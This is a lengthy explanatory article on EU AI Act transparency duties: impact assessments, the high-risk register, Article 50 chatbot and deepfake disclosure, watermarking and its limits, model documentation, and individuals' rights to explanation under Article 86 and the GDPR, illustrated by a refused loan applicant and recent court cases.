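Before a bank first uses a credit-scoring system, it must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Holistic AI's *Article 27* reproduces the amended text of this rule, which applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers that use AI to sort job applications are therefore exempt, although Annex III also covers recruitment.

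The bank has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also state who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. It has to take account of the provider's instructions when it assesses the risks, so anything they omit can easily be missing from the assessment too. In similar cases, the bank may rely on an assessment the provider has already carried out. The assessment does not have to cover whether refused applicants will get reasons or whether those reasons will be true.

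The bank submits the results to the market surveillance authority in a completed questionnaire, for which the EU's AI Office must supply the template. Article 27 does not require the bank to publish the results or show them to applicants. The Omnibus lets the bank refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of writing the same things twice. This is sensible, but an official reading a questionnaire full of cross-references will also need the data protection assessment.

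### The public register

The provider must register an Annex III system in an EU database before selling it. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, most entries will be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Under *Annex VIII*, they include a concise description of the system's inputs and operating logic, as well as the instructions for use, so the manual that the scoring company writes for the bank becomes public.

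The applicant may still never find it, because the bank doesn't have to tell her which product it used, and the European Commission's *Article 49* requires only public authorities, and those acting for them, to register as deployers. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 131*, other deployers may register voluntarily. If a welfare office had refused her a benefit, she could look up the office's entry, follow its link to the provider's entry and instructions, and read a summary of the impact assessment. A public authority may not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system is not in the database.

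High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even these entries omit the system's operating logic and instructions for use.

The Omnibus cut the entries for one group of systems: those that fall within an Annex III area but that the provider has judged not to be high-risk. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have abolished registration for these systems. Parliament and Council kept it but deleted two fields. As the older text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* shows, these were a short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider must still name the legal condition on which it relies, for example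 that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Outsiders will see that claim without the argument for it, although authorities can request the full assessment. (The lawmakers forgot to tidy up: Article 49 still refers to one of the deleted fields.)

The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* is unfinished. In August 2026 its website still carried the label "POC", presumably for "proof of concept".

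### A one-page example

The table outlines the instructions for use of the neural network that scored the applicant at 52. The product and all its figures are invented. The other two columns show what the bank could tell her from each item and what it could not, either because the instructions don't include it or because it would be false.

| Instructions for use | The bank could tell her | The bank could not tell her |
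|---|---|---|
| **Purpose.** Estimates the risk that a private borrower will fall 90 days behind within a year. Not for business loans. | That software estimated her risk of falling behind | Why the pass mark is 60: the bank set that itself |
| **Reading the score.** Of past borrowers with a score of 52, 9 in 100 fell behind; at 60, 5 in 100. | Her score and these figures | That she would have fallen behind |
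| **Accuracy.** Given one borrower who fell behind and one who did not, the system scores the first lower in 78% of pairs. | The figure | Whether her own score is right |
| **Groups.** The figure is 69% for self-employed people, who made up 4% of the training data. | If she is self-employed, that her score is less reliable | How well the score works for recent migrants: the instructions give no figure |
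| **Inputs.** Income, debts and 36 months of payment history. | Which data the bank entered, so that she can correct them | How much each input counts: only the technical file covers this |
| **Known risks.** Credit records sometimes mix up people with the same name. | That this happens, and how to check | That it did not happen to her, unless someone has looked |
| **Explanations.** Each score comes with the three inputs that lowered it most. A separate method estimates them. | The three inputs, with the warning that they are estimates | That her debts caused the refusal, or that paying them off would get her to 60 |
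| **Oversight.** An officer should review every score from 50 to 59 and may override it. | That an officer reviewed her case, if one did | That a person made the decision, if the officer only confirmed the score |
| **Logs.** The system stores the date, model version and score. | Which version scored her | Which data the system used that day, unless the bank kept its own copy |

Commercial secrecy would be a poor reason to withhold anything in the left-hand column, since the provider must publish that information in the register. But the provider also decides how much detail goes into the instructions. Schnurr notes that summarised information can protect trade secrets, provided that enough detail remains for deployers to draw useful conclusions. Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, are more critical of secrecy and want lawmakers to re-examine and limit it. They consider disclosure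 necessary for accountable AI, but not sufficient.

In this example, more disclosure would help with the weights and the missing figures for migrants, but the three estimated inputs would still not be a record of what the network did. The manual's warning that they are estimates is the sentence most likely to be left out of the refusal letter, and Article 26(11) doesn't oblige the bank to include it.

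## What must be disclosed about chatbots, generated content and the models behind them?

Most of the duties that would help the loan applicant start in December 2027, but Article 50 of the AI Act already applies if she uses the chat on the bank's website to ask about her refusal. It took effect on 2 August 2026 and covers old and new systems in every risk class. Its four duties, two for providers and two for deployers, require them to tell people that AI is involved but not to give reasons for what the system did.

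The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point. Breaches of the duties fall under the middle of the Act's three tiers of fines.

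### Chatbots and agents

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. For the bank's chatbot, this duty normally falls on the software company that made it. A line at the top of the chat window would be enough. The Commission rejects common website notices such as a clause in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant" on its own or a general banner saying the site uses AI. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more easily misled, such as in financial advice and complaints handling. The chatbot must also say that it is an AI whenever a customer asks.

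The rule also covers AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. If the applicant had an agent write to ten other lenders, the European Commission would expect the agent to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The wording of Article 50(1) mentions only the fact of interacting with an AI system, so a court might not agree with the Commission that the agent must disclose whom it is acting for.

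There are two exceptions. The provider doesn't have to give notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, which the Commission limits to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't. The other exception is for systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, such as an AI undercover agent. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public still needs a notice.

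The credit score falls outside Article 50(1) because the applicant never interacts with the scoring system. A refusal letter can also fall outside it if a language model drafts the letter and a loan officer properly reviews and sends it. The applicant is then dealing with the officer, and nobody has to tell her that the model wrote the reasons.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

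Article 50(3) applies to deployers of systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, or use such data to sort people into categories. A museum that estimates visitors' ages from their faces, for example, has to put up a notice at every entrance to the room. The notice only has to state that the system is in operation. Visitors learn the purpose from the separate notice that data protection law requires.

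Emotion recognition systems that the Act does not ban are also high-risk. Deployers must still give notice now, because neither the postponement of the high-risk rules nor the exemption for older systems affects this duty.

The exception for crime is wider here than for chatbots. Police may use these systems without notice if their general legal powers permit it and appropriate safeguards are in place. No law has to authorise the secrecy explicitly.

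### Deepfakes and texts of public interest

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A bank advertisement showing a realistic but invented customer therefore probably needs a label, but an advertisement showing mice arguing about cheese does not. Films, satire and other evidently creative works can disclose the deepfake less obtrusively, for instance in the opening credits.

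Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a storm warning on a weather service's social media page. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission requires the review to cover substance, including the facts, and not just spelling. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. Neither rule applies to the bank's refusal letter to the applicant, because the bank doesn't publish it.

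Both labelling rules exempt uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The European Commission also lists deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and spread on social media as outside the deployer's duty, which leaves a larger gap. Platforms that only pass these deepfakes on are not deployers either, though separate EU rules may require the largest platforms to act. The only disclosure the AI Act guarantees for these deepfakes is the invisible mark that the generator's maker must add.

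### The marking duty and the code of practice

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. For example, a student who asks a chatbot to summarise an article should get a text that software can recognise as AI-generated. Providers of such systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

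The duty does not cover standard editing or changes that preserve the substance of the user's material, so a provider must mark a summary but not a translation or a spelling correction. An exception again applies to crime-fighting systems. The Commission also excludes source code, very short outputs such as image captions, and some technical documents that stay inside a company.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June, is a voluntary code on how to mark content. One section covers marking by providers, and the other covers labels on deepfakes and published text. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same name, six independent experts held three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants during the drafting.

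By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the code, and about half were small and recent companies, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the section on marking. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have assessed the code as adequate, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and the Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with the code's one by one.

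The code offers a free EU icon for labels with the letters "AI", and some versions add "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several member states, people understood the versions with the extra word better. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label is meant to show that content has an artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy. An accurate AI-generated reconstruction of an accident may need a label, but a misleading photograph staged by hand does not.

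### What the parties disputed

BSA, a software industry association, objected to an earlier draft that treated source code as ordinary text, because programmers reformat, restructure and translate code in ways that would destroy a mark. The Commission's exclusion of source code meets that objection. BSA also argued that a tag becomes a false positive once a person has substantially rewritten the content. The final code of practice lets signatories change metadata when necessary to keep it accurate, but under the guidelines, content that mixes human and AI work still counts as synthetic.

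WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, wanted to protect people who make content by letting signatories delete personal information from the record of a file's origin, either at the person's request or when the record doesn't need it. The final code discourages adding private information to the record unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, but contains no such express exception.

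The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Making AI transparency work* (2026), questioned whether mandatory watermarks were feasible and proportionate for every kind of content. The drafters kept watermarks mandatory, except for very short text and for products, such as car navigation systems, whose output cannot leave the device.

Google signed the Code of Practice but kept its reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warns that many overlapping labels would make it harder for people to get clear context, and PPC Land reports a similar warning from Meta. Both companies would have less to do if there were fewer labels, but the Commission partly shares their concern. Its guidelines warn of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere.

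### How marks work, and how they fail

The code usually requires two layers of marking, because its drafters concluded that no single technique is good enough for most content that can spread online. The first is *signed metadata*, a note attached to the file. The generator writes in the note that the content is artificial, then uses a secret key to add a digital signature that depends on both the note and the content. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether either has changed since. C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news media, considers it the only technology that fits the code's description.

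A signature exposes a forged note but does not help when the note is missing. A screenshot of a marked image is a new file without the note, and a missing note does not show whether the picture is a real photograph. Text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata at all.

The second layer is a *watermark*, a pattern in the content itself. In an image, the generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a detector checks for that pattern. The mark can survive a screenshot, and under the code it should also withstand other everyday treatment, including compression, cropping, and printing and scanning. Attackers may try to remove it, for example by having another model regenerate the image. They may also copy a watermark from an artificial image onto a genuine photograph, which would make real evidence look fake.

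A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. In a common method, the system uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into two halves at each step, called green and red, and favours the green half too slightly for readers to notice. A detector with the key then counts the green words. They make up about half of what a human writes without knowing the key, and a larger share of the watermarked system's text.

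Suppose a text has 200 words and the system picks green words 70% of the time. A human text will contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7 (√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5)), and the AI text about 140. If someone paraphrases the AI text so that only half its words still carry the bias, the expected count falls to 120. The provider must decide how many green words are enough to flag a text. The table shows the results for two thresholds, calculated for this simplified scheme rather than measured on a real product.

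| Green words needed to flag a text | Original AI text detected | Paraphrased AI text detected | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 95% | 8% | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 115 | over 99.9% | 79% | 2% |

With the strict threshold, almost nobody faces a false accusation, but paraphrasing defeats the detector. The looser threshold catches most paraphrased texts, but if 1,000 students at a university handed in their own work, it would flag about 20 of them. The choice is easier with longer texts because chance affects the result less. For the same reason, the code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Bontcheva and colleagues consider 200 tokens about the shortest length at which current methods are even minimally reliable.

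Providers may add a third technique, matching against stored records, but this alone does not satisfy the code. For text, they can log what the system generates and search the log later. For images and sound, they can store a *fingerprint*, a condensed description that should stay recognisable after small changes. Searching a verbatim log can miss a paraphrase, and a fingerprint loose enough to recognise an altered image may also match a similar one that no AI produced. Because logs also contain the text people asked the system to write, the code requires limited retention and gives users control over what the provider keeps.

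Forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI in unmarked content, are optional. The drafters judged them too immature to meet the legal requirements.

### The legal test

Article 50(2) requires technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In the European Commission's reading, a solution is effective if people can use it to recognise artificial content, and interoperable if it works across different companies' systems. It is reliable if it identifies unaltered content correctly, and robust if it still identifies content correctly after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks. The strict threshold in the table would produce a watermark that is fairly reliable but not at all robust against paraphrasing.

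Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry practice. They must show the documentation to an authority that gives reasons for asking, but the code does not require them to publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot easily compare companies' watermarks or check whether a company's "high level of reliability" means 90% or 99.9%.

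IPTC concludes that no current technical solution meets all four criteria. Providers can still comply, because the law requires only what is feasible. They may take into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the Commission equates with accepted good practice rather than the latest research. But feasibility is an objective standard, so a provider's own lack of money or skill doesn't excuse a weak mark. Providers must also improve their marks as methods improve.

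This is more honest than promising perfect detection, but it limits what anyone can infer from a result. A valid mark is decent evidence that a particular system generated the content, unless someone copied the mark from elsewhere. A missing mark proves very little, because the content may be written by a human, paraphrased, stripped of its metadata or from a provider that ignores the law.

Signatories must generally let the public check content free of charge, though small providers may charge for heavy use. But they may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities, because unreliable results could mislead other people. If a language model wrote the applicant's refusal letter and the text is long enough, it should carry a watermark, but she may have no way to check. Even an expert might have to try each company's detector in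 turn, since signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together.

### The models behind the systems

A chatbot usually consists of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, and the software around it. The two often come from different companies. Article 50 binds the provider of the finished system. The European Commission only encourages companies that supply just the model to build in marking of AI-generated content, though this would spare many smaller companies from developing their own.

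Model providers have had separate duties under Article 53 since August 2025, including preparing two sets of documentation. The fuller set must be given on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. It covers the model's design, training and testing process, evaluation results, data origin, and the computing power and energy used. The AI Office can also inspect models itself. The other set is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Its minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, size and architecture, the formats it accepts, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data, but not evaluation results.

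Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documentation if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, and the model is not powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

If the bank builds its own chatbot on a language model, it is the provider of the chatbot and gets the documentation for downstream companies, which includes, for example, how much text the model can process at once and what uses the licence prohibits. If the bank buys a finished chatbot, the documentation goes to the chatbot company. Article 53 doesn't require that company to pass anything on, and neither does Article 13, which requires instructions for use only for high-risk systems. The bank will have to negotiate for the information in its contract.

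A company that used the model to score borrowers would need much more than this documentation. The minimum list does not cover accuracy in lending decisions, either overall or for self-employed applicants, so the company would have to run its own tests to meet its duties for high-risk systems. It could ask the model supplier for help under the written agreement that the Act requires between them. The documentation does not explain individual outputs, and whether the model can explain them truthfully is a separate problem.

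### The summary of training content

Article 53 also requires providers to publish a summary of the content used to train the model, even if the model is open-source. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, providers name the main public datasets and give general information about licensed, user and synthetic data. They must also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content collected from them, with a lower requirement for small companies. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

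The summary is mainly useful to copyright holders, who can see whether a provider collected a lot of material from their site. A newspaper may find its domain on the list, but the list won't show which articles the provider used. A small blog may not appear even if the provider copied all of it. The bank could learn that a model's training data came largely from English-language websites and decide to test the chatbot carefully in Slovak. But if the chatbot gives the applicant the wrong reason for her refusal, the summary won't help anyone find out what caused the error.

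A separate voluntary code helps model providers comply with Article 53 and the Act's safety rules. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign it, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the code restricted innovation, although it signed the code on marking a year later. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made no commitment under the transparency chapter. Both companies must still comply with Article 53.

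## What explanation can a person demand when a system helped decide about them?

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the organisation that made a decision about her to explain it, whereas the notices that Article 50 requires do not have to give reasons. The European Commission's original proposal contained no right to an explanation. According to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong decisions, and the right was added later with little discussion. An older right in data protection law provides much of the same protection, and courts have already built up a body of decisions on it.

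### Who can use Article 86

Under the current wording, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person must meet several conditions. The decision has to come from a deployer, so the loan applicant writes to her bank. If the bank can't explain the score, the bank is responsible for getting help from the software company.

The right also applies only if the bank decided "on the basis of the output" of the system. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, takes this to mean decisions based mainly on the output, which is narrower than the quoted wording. AlgoSoc thinks the system's part in the decision can range from advisory to decisive. This reading fits the text better, because the bank has to explain what role the system played, and there would be little to explain if that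 role always had to be decisive. So the right probably extends to a refusal by an officer who weighed the score against other factors.

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and it excludes those for critical infrastructure. It therefore gives no right to an explanation to a household that loses power because software disconnected its street, or to a patient whose hospital relied on software that is high-risk only as part of a medical device. A bank's fraud filter is not covered either, because point 5(b) of Annex III exempts systems used to detect financial fraud.

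A provider can also take some systems out of the high-risk class through its own assessment. AlgoSoc warns that people could lose their right to an explanation this way, since operators may argue that a system only does preparatory work. This is less of a risk for credit scores than for software that checks whether an application is complete, because under Article 6(3) an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. If the checking software overlooks an applicant's payslips and the bank turns her down for missing documents, she may have no right to an explanation under the Act.

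The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Data protection law uses almost the same phrase, and its drafters gave the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A refused loan should therefore qualify, but it is less clear whether a slightly higher interest rate would.

The person must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The test is what she believes, even if a bank argues that nobody has a fundamental right to a loan, so she should not have to prove discrimination before she gets the information that might reveal it. A court could still expect her to name a right and give some reason, such as a suspicion that her postcode counted against her. EU or national law may further restrict the right to an explanation.

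### What the bank has to tell her

Article 86 entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. To describe the role, the bank would have to tell her whether it automatically refuses everyone who scores below 60, whether an officer looked at her file and whether that officer could have overruled the score. For the main elements, it might write that she scored 52 and the pass mark is 60. This would be accurate but nearly useless to her, because she still couldn't tell whether the system had counted a loan she has already repaid.

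If the score settled the matter, whatever lowered it was a main element of the refusal. The bank could still argue that it owes the applicant nothing more because the article covers the main elements of the decision, not of the score, but this argument is weak. A recital of the Act, which AlgoSoc quotes, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and she can't do much with a bare number. If the officer had her own reasons, such as the applicant's job contract ending next spring, the bank would have to include those too.

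Article 86 sets no deadline and prescribes no form. Like UNESCO's paragraphs on explanation, it doesn't expressly require the explanation to be accurate.

### The older right, and the dispute over it

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has bound every *controller*, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to have software alone make decisions about them that have legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human step in, give their view and contest the decision.

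Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person ask whether a controller makes solely automated decisions about her that have legal or similarly significant effects. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences for her. The controller normally has a month to answer.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears only in the non-binding recital 71, which lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) concluded that people could learn only in general terms how a system works. It noted that Parliament had wanted the explanation in an article, but the final text put it only in the recital. The phrase about logic also appears in the rules on what a controller must tell people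 when it collects their data, before there is a decision to explain.

Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that information is meaningful if the person can use it, above all to exercise her rights against an automated decision. Kaminski (2019), whom BEUC quotes, similarly argued that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see them.

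Credit agencies also argued that they decided nothing, because the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice largely removed this defence in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates credit scores and sells them to banks and shops. When a person whose loan application had failed asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA explained only the outlines of its method and said the decision was the lender's. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the customer could get a proper explanation from neither, as Blasek (2025) shows in a diagram. Blasek also notes that in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected the score formula, the weighting of its elements and the choice of comparison groups as trade secrets.

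The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The agency that calculates the score can therefore owe an explanation even though the lender refuses the loan. The same reasoning should apply to a bank that runs its own software and whose officers approve nearly every result, although the Court was not considering such a case.

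### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

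The company had given her a score that showed very good creditworthiness and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. A person with that score should have no trouble getting a €10 contract. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court that later referred the case to the Court of Justice, considered it highly probable that the company's information was false.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. It gave the company two weeks to provide meaningful information or to justify why it couldn't. The company provided nothing further, so CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. In January 2020 the city refused, saying the company had already done enough.

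She took the city to the Vienna court, which faced a practical difficulty. Under Austrian law, an enforcement order must leave no doubt about what the company has to do, and "meaningful information" leaves plenty. The court therefore appointed a university professor to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
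- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The ranges would show CK where the thresholds lay. The loan applicant, for instance, would learn from her scorecard that three years in the same job earn 28 points, and how many more years she would need to earn more points.

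With these four items, CK could do the calculation herself and compare the result with the score the operator had acted on. But a company could invent a formula that gives the right result for one person. Inventing one that fits many scores already sold to customers is much harder, so the expert added a test. The company would have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, at least 100 of them, and disclose who had ordered each one. It would then document the calculation for all 100, or for at least 25 that the court selected, and justify every deviation. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the company's systems.

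Neither Article 86 nor UNESCO's recommendation provides such a concrete way to check whether an individual explanation is true. But the test would expose other people's credit data, and the company would lose control of a formula it sells. The Vienna court therefore also asked whether a court or authority could examine such material without showing it to CK.

### What the Court decided

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The ruling settled the main point of the 2017 dispute. The Court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

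Under the judgment, the controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be truthful, so a bank would break this rule if it sent a clear and plausible list of reasons that its model had not followed.

Sending the person a complex formula (paragraph 59) or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Complexity doesn't excuse failing to explain the decision (paragraph 61), so a bank can't reply that its neural network is too complicated to explain. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the system used.

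For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the loan applicant how far different data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). Her bank could write that she would have scored 72 if her debts had been below a third of her income. The bank can check this by running the model again with the changed figure, even if nobody understands how the model works internally. The statement may still leave out something she would want to know, such as that a different postcode would also have got her the loan.

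The Court said that if the company had shown CK a different profile from the one it had produced for the operator, she could demand the real one. The company would also have to explain how it had arrived at that profile and why it differed from the favourable score.

A company that wants to withhold information because of trade secrets or other people's data must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see (paragraphs 74 to 76). An Austrian provision generally denied access that would endanger a business secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

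The judgment gives CK much less on proof. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to establish that the explanation was true, and warned that otherwise every company could give false information without being caught. The Court of Justice adopted neither the expert's list nor the test with 100 other scores. A company's explanation must be truthful and brief, and the material CK would need to check it is far too long to count as an explanation. An authority could ask the company for a short explanation for her and the formula for itself, since the GDPR lets it obtain any information it needs for its work. Without such help, CK would mostly have to trust that the company's explanation was true.

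### After the judgment

No later decision in CK's case seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether she has received an explanation in the seven years since a final ruling in her favour.

The judgment had a quicker effect on other Austrian cases. Within two weeks, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the national data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably no longer be enough and that each explanation had to address the individual case. It added that agencies that claimed secrecy should be ready to give the authority the material, and that breaches could lead to fines.

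Some credit agencies had denied making automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a case in which the Federal Administrative Court rejected this defence because the agency's customers relied substantially on its scores. In September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided a complaint that the privacy group noyb had brought for a consumer against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the authority found that KSV1870 had unlawfully used fully automated scoring to deny the consumer energy services. The same article reports that a court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered SCHUFA to give individual reasons for a score of 85.96%.

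In June 2026, however, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) limited the right. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and he later asked the credit agency for an explanation. The lower court ruled for him because the agency's customers generally relied on its scores. The agency appealed, asking whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision about him. The Supreme Administrative Court sided with the agency because Article 15(1)(h) requires a concrete decision about the person with a legal or similarly serious effect, and the lower court had not established one.

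This makes little difference to the loan applicant, who has a refusal letter, but it is an obstacle for an online shopper who only notices that the website doesn't offer payment by invoice. The shopper may not know that anyone looked up a score, let alone be able to show that the shop acted on it.

According to *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), from the German court LG Bayreuth, if a company pays for an agency's scores, courts should presume that the score strongly influenced its decision unless someone proves otherwise. This makes the customer's case easier, but the customer would still need to identify a decision.

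In a second ruling on the same day in June, the Supreme Administrative Court held that the general economic statistics behind a credit score are not personal data, so people can't obtain them through the ordinary right to a copy of their data. PPC Land stresses that the court left open whether an agency must disclose them as part of an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The Court of Justice will probably have to return to the subject. Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, report another request for a ruling on automated credit scoring and Article 22.

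### What Article 86 adds when a person decides

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. The phrase "to the extent" can also be read to mean that Article 86 can still supply what the GDPR explanation leaves out, such as the officer's own reasons for following the score.

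The new right matters most where a human actually makes the final decision, because Article 22 of the GDPR is limited to solely automated decisions. AlgoSoc expects the right to be useful for decisions on public services and benefits, where algorithms often contribute but officials decide. It may also help where a system affects people without processing personal data, such as one that organises work using anonymised location data. The table applies both rights to the loan, assuming both are in force.

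| How the bank reached its refusal | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses every score below 60 | Yes | Little or nothing to add |
| An officer approves practically every result | Probably, after *SCHUFA* | Little to add if the GDPR applies |
| An officer studies the file, weighs the score and sometimes overrules it | Probably not | Yes |
| The fraud filter blocks the application automatically | Yes, if the effect on her is serious enough | No, because the filter is not high-risk |
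| An officer decides without seeing the score | No | No |

The applicant can't tell from her refusal letter which row describes her case. A bank that doesn't want to explain its decision has an incentive to stress the officer's judgement when she cites the GDPR, and to play down the score when she cites Article 86. Doing both in one reply is harder, so she is better off citing both in the same letter.

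For consumer loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also entitles borrowers to a clear explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their personal data, even if a loan officer makes the decision. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act adds little for loans the directive covers.

An ordinary job applicant has no equivalent. If a recruiter considers a software ranking and then rejects her, Article 86 may be her only right to an explanation of what the ranking contributed.

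### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

The job applicant may not be able to use the right today. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III to December 2027, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has applied in general since 2 August 2026.

The right is arguably already in force. Lawmakers listed the sections they wanted to postpone, and Article 86 isn't in any of them. The official text as of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to it. The article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can look up whether recruitment software is on that list. The delay was mainly due to missing technical standards, which have little to do with this right. An employer doesn't need a European standard to tell a candidate that software ranked her 40th and that the recruiter only read the top 20 applications.

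The case against applying Article 86 now begins with its restriction to high-risk systems. Article 6, which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Until it applies, there are arguably no high-risk systems in the legal sense, and so nothing for Article 86 to cover. Article 6 also contains the exceptions for harmless systems, so a court that applied Article 86 now would have to ignore those exceptions or bring them into force early.

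Article 86's absence from the postponement also proves little. Lawmakers also left out Article 49, the duty to register high-risk systems, although the register isn't open yet. They may have seen no need to postpone provisions that can't operate without Article 6.

The case against applying Article 86 now seems somewhat stronger, because a right that depends on a legal category is hard to apply before that category exists. If a court agreed, the wait could last well beyond December 2027, because an employer could argue that the exemption for older systems also covers Article 86. A candidate can still ask for an explanation now, but she should also cite the GDPR, which undoubtedly applies.

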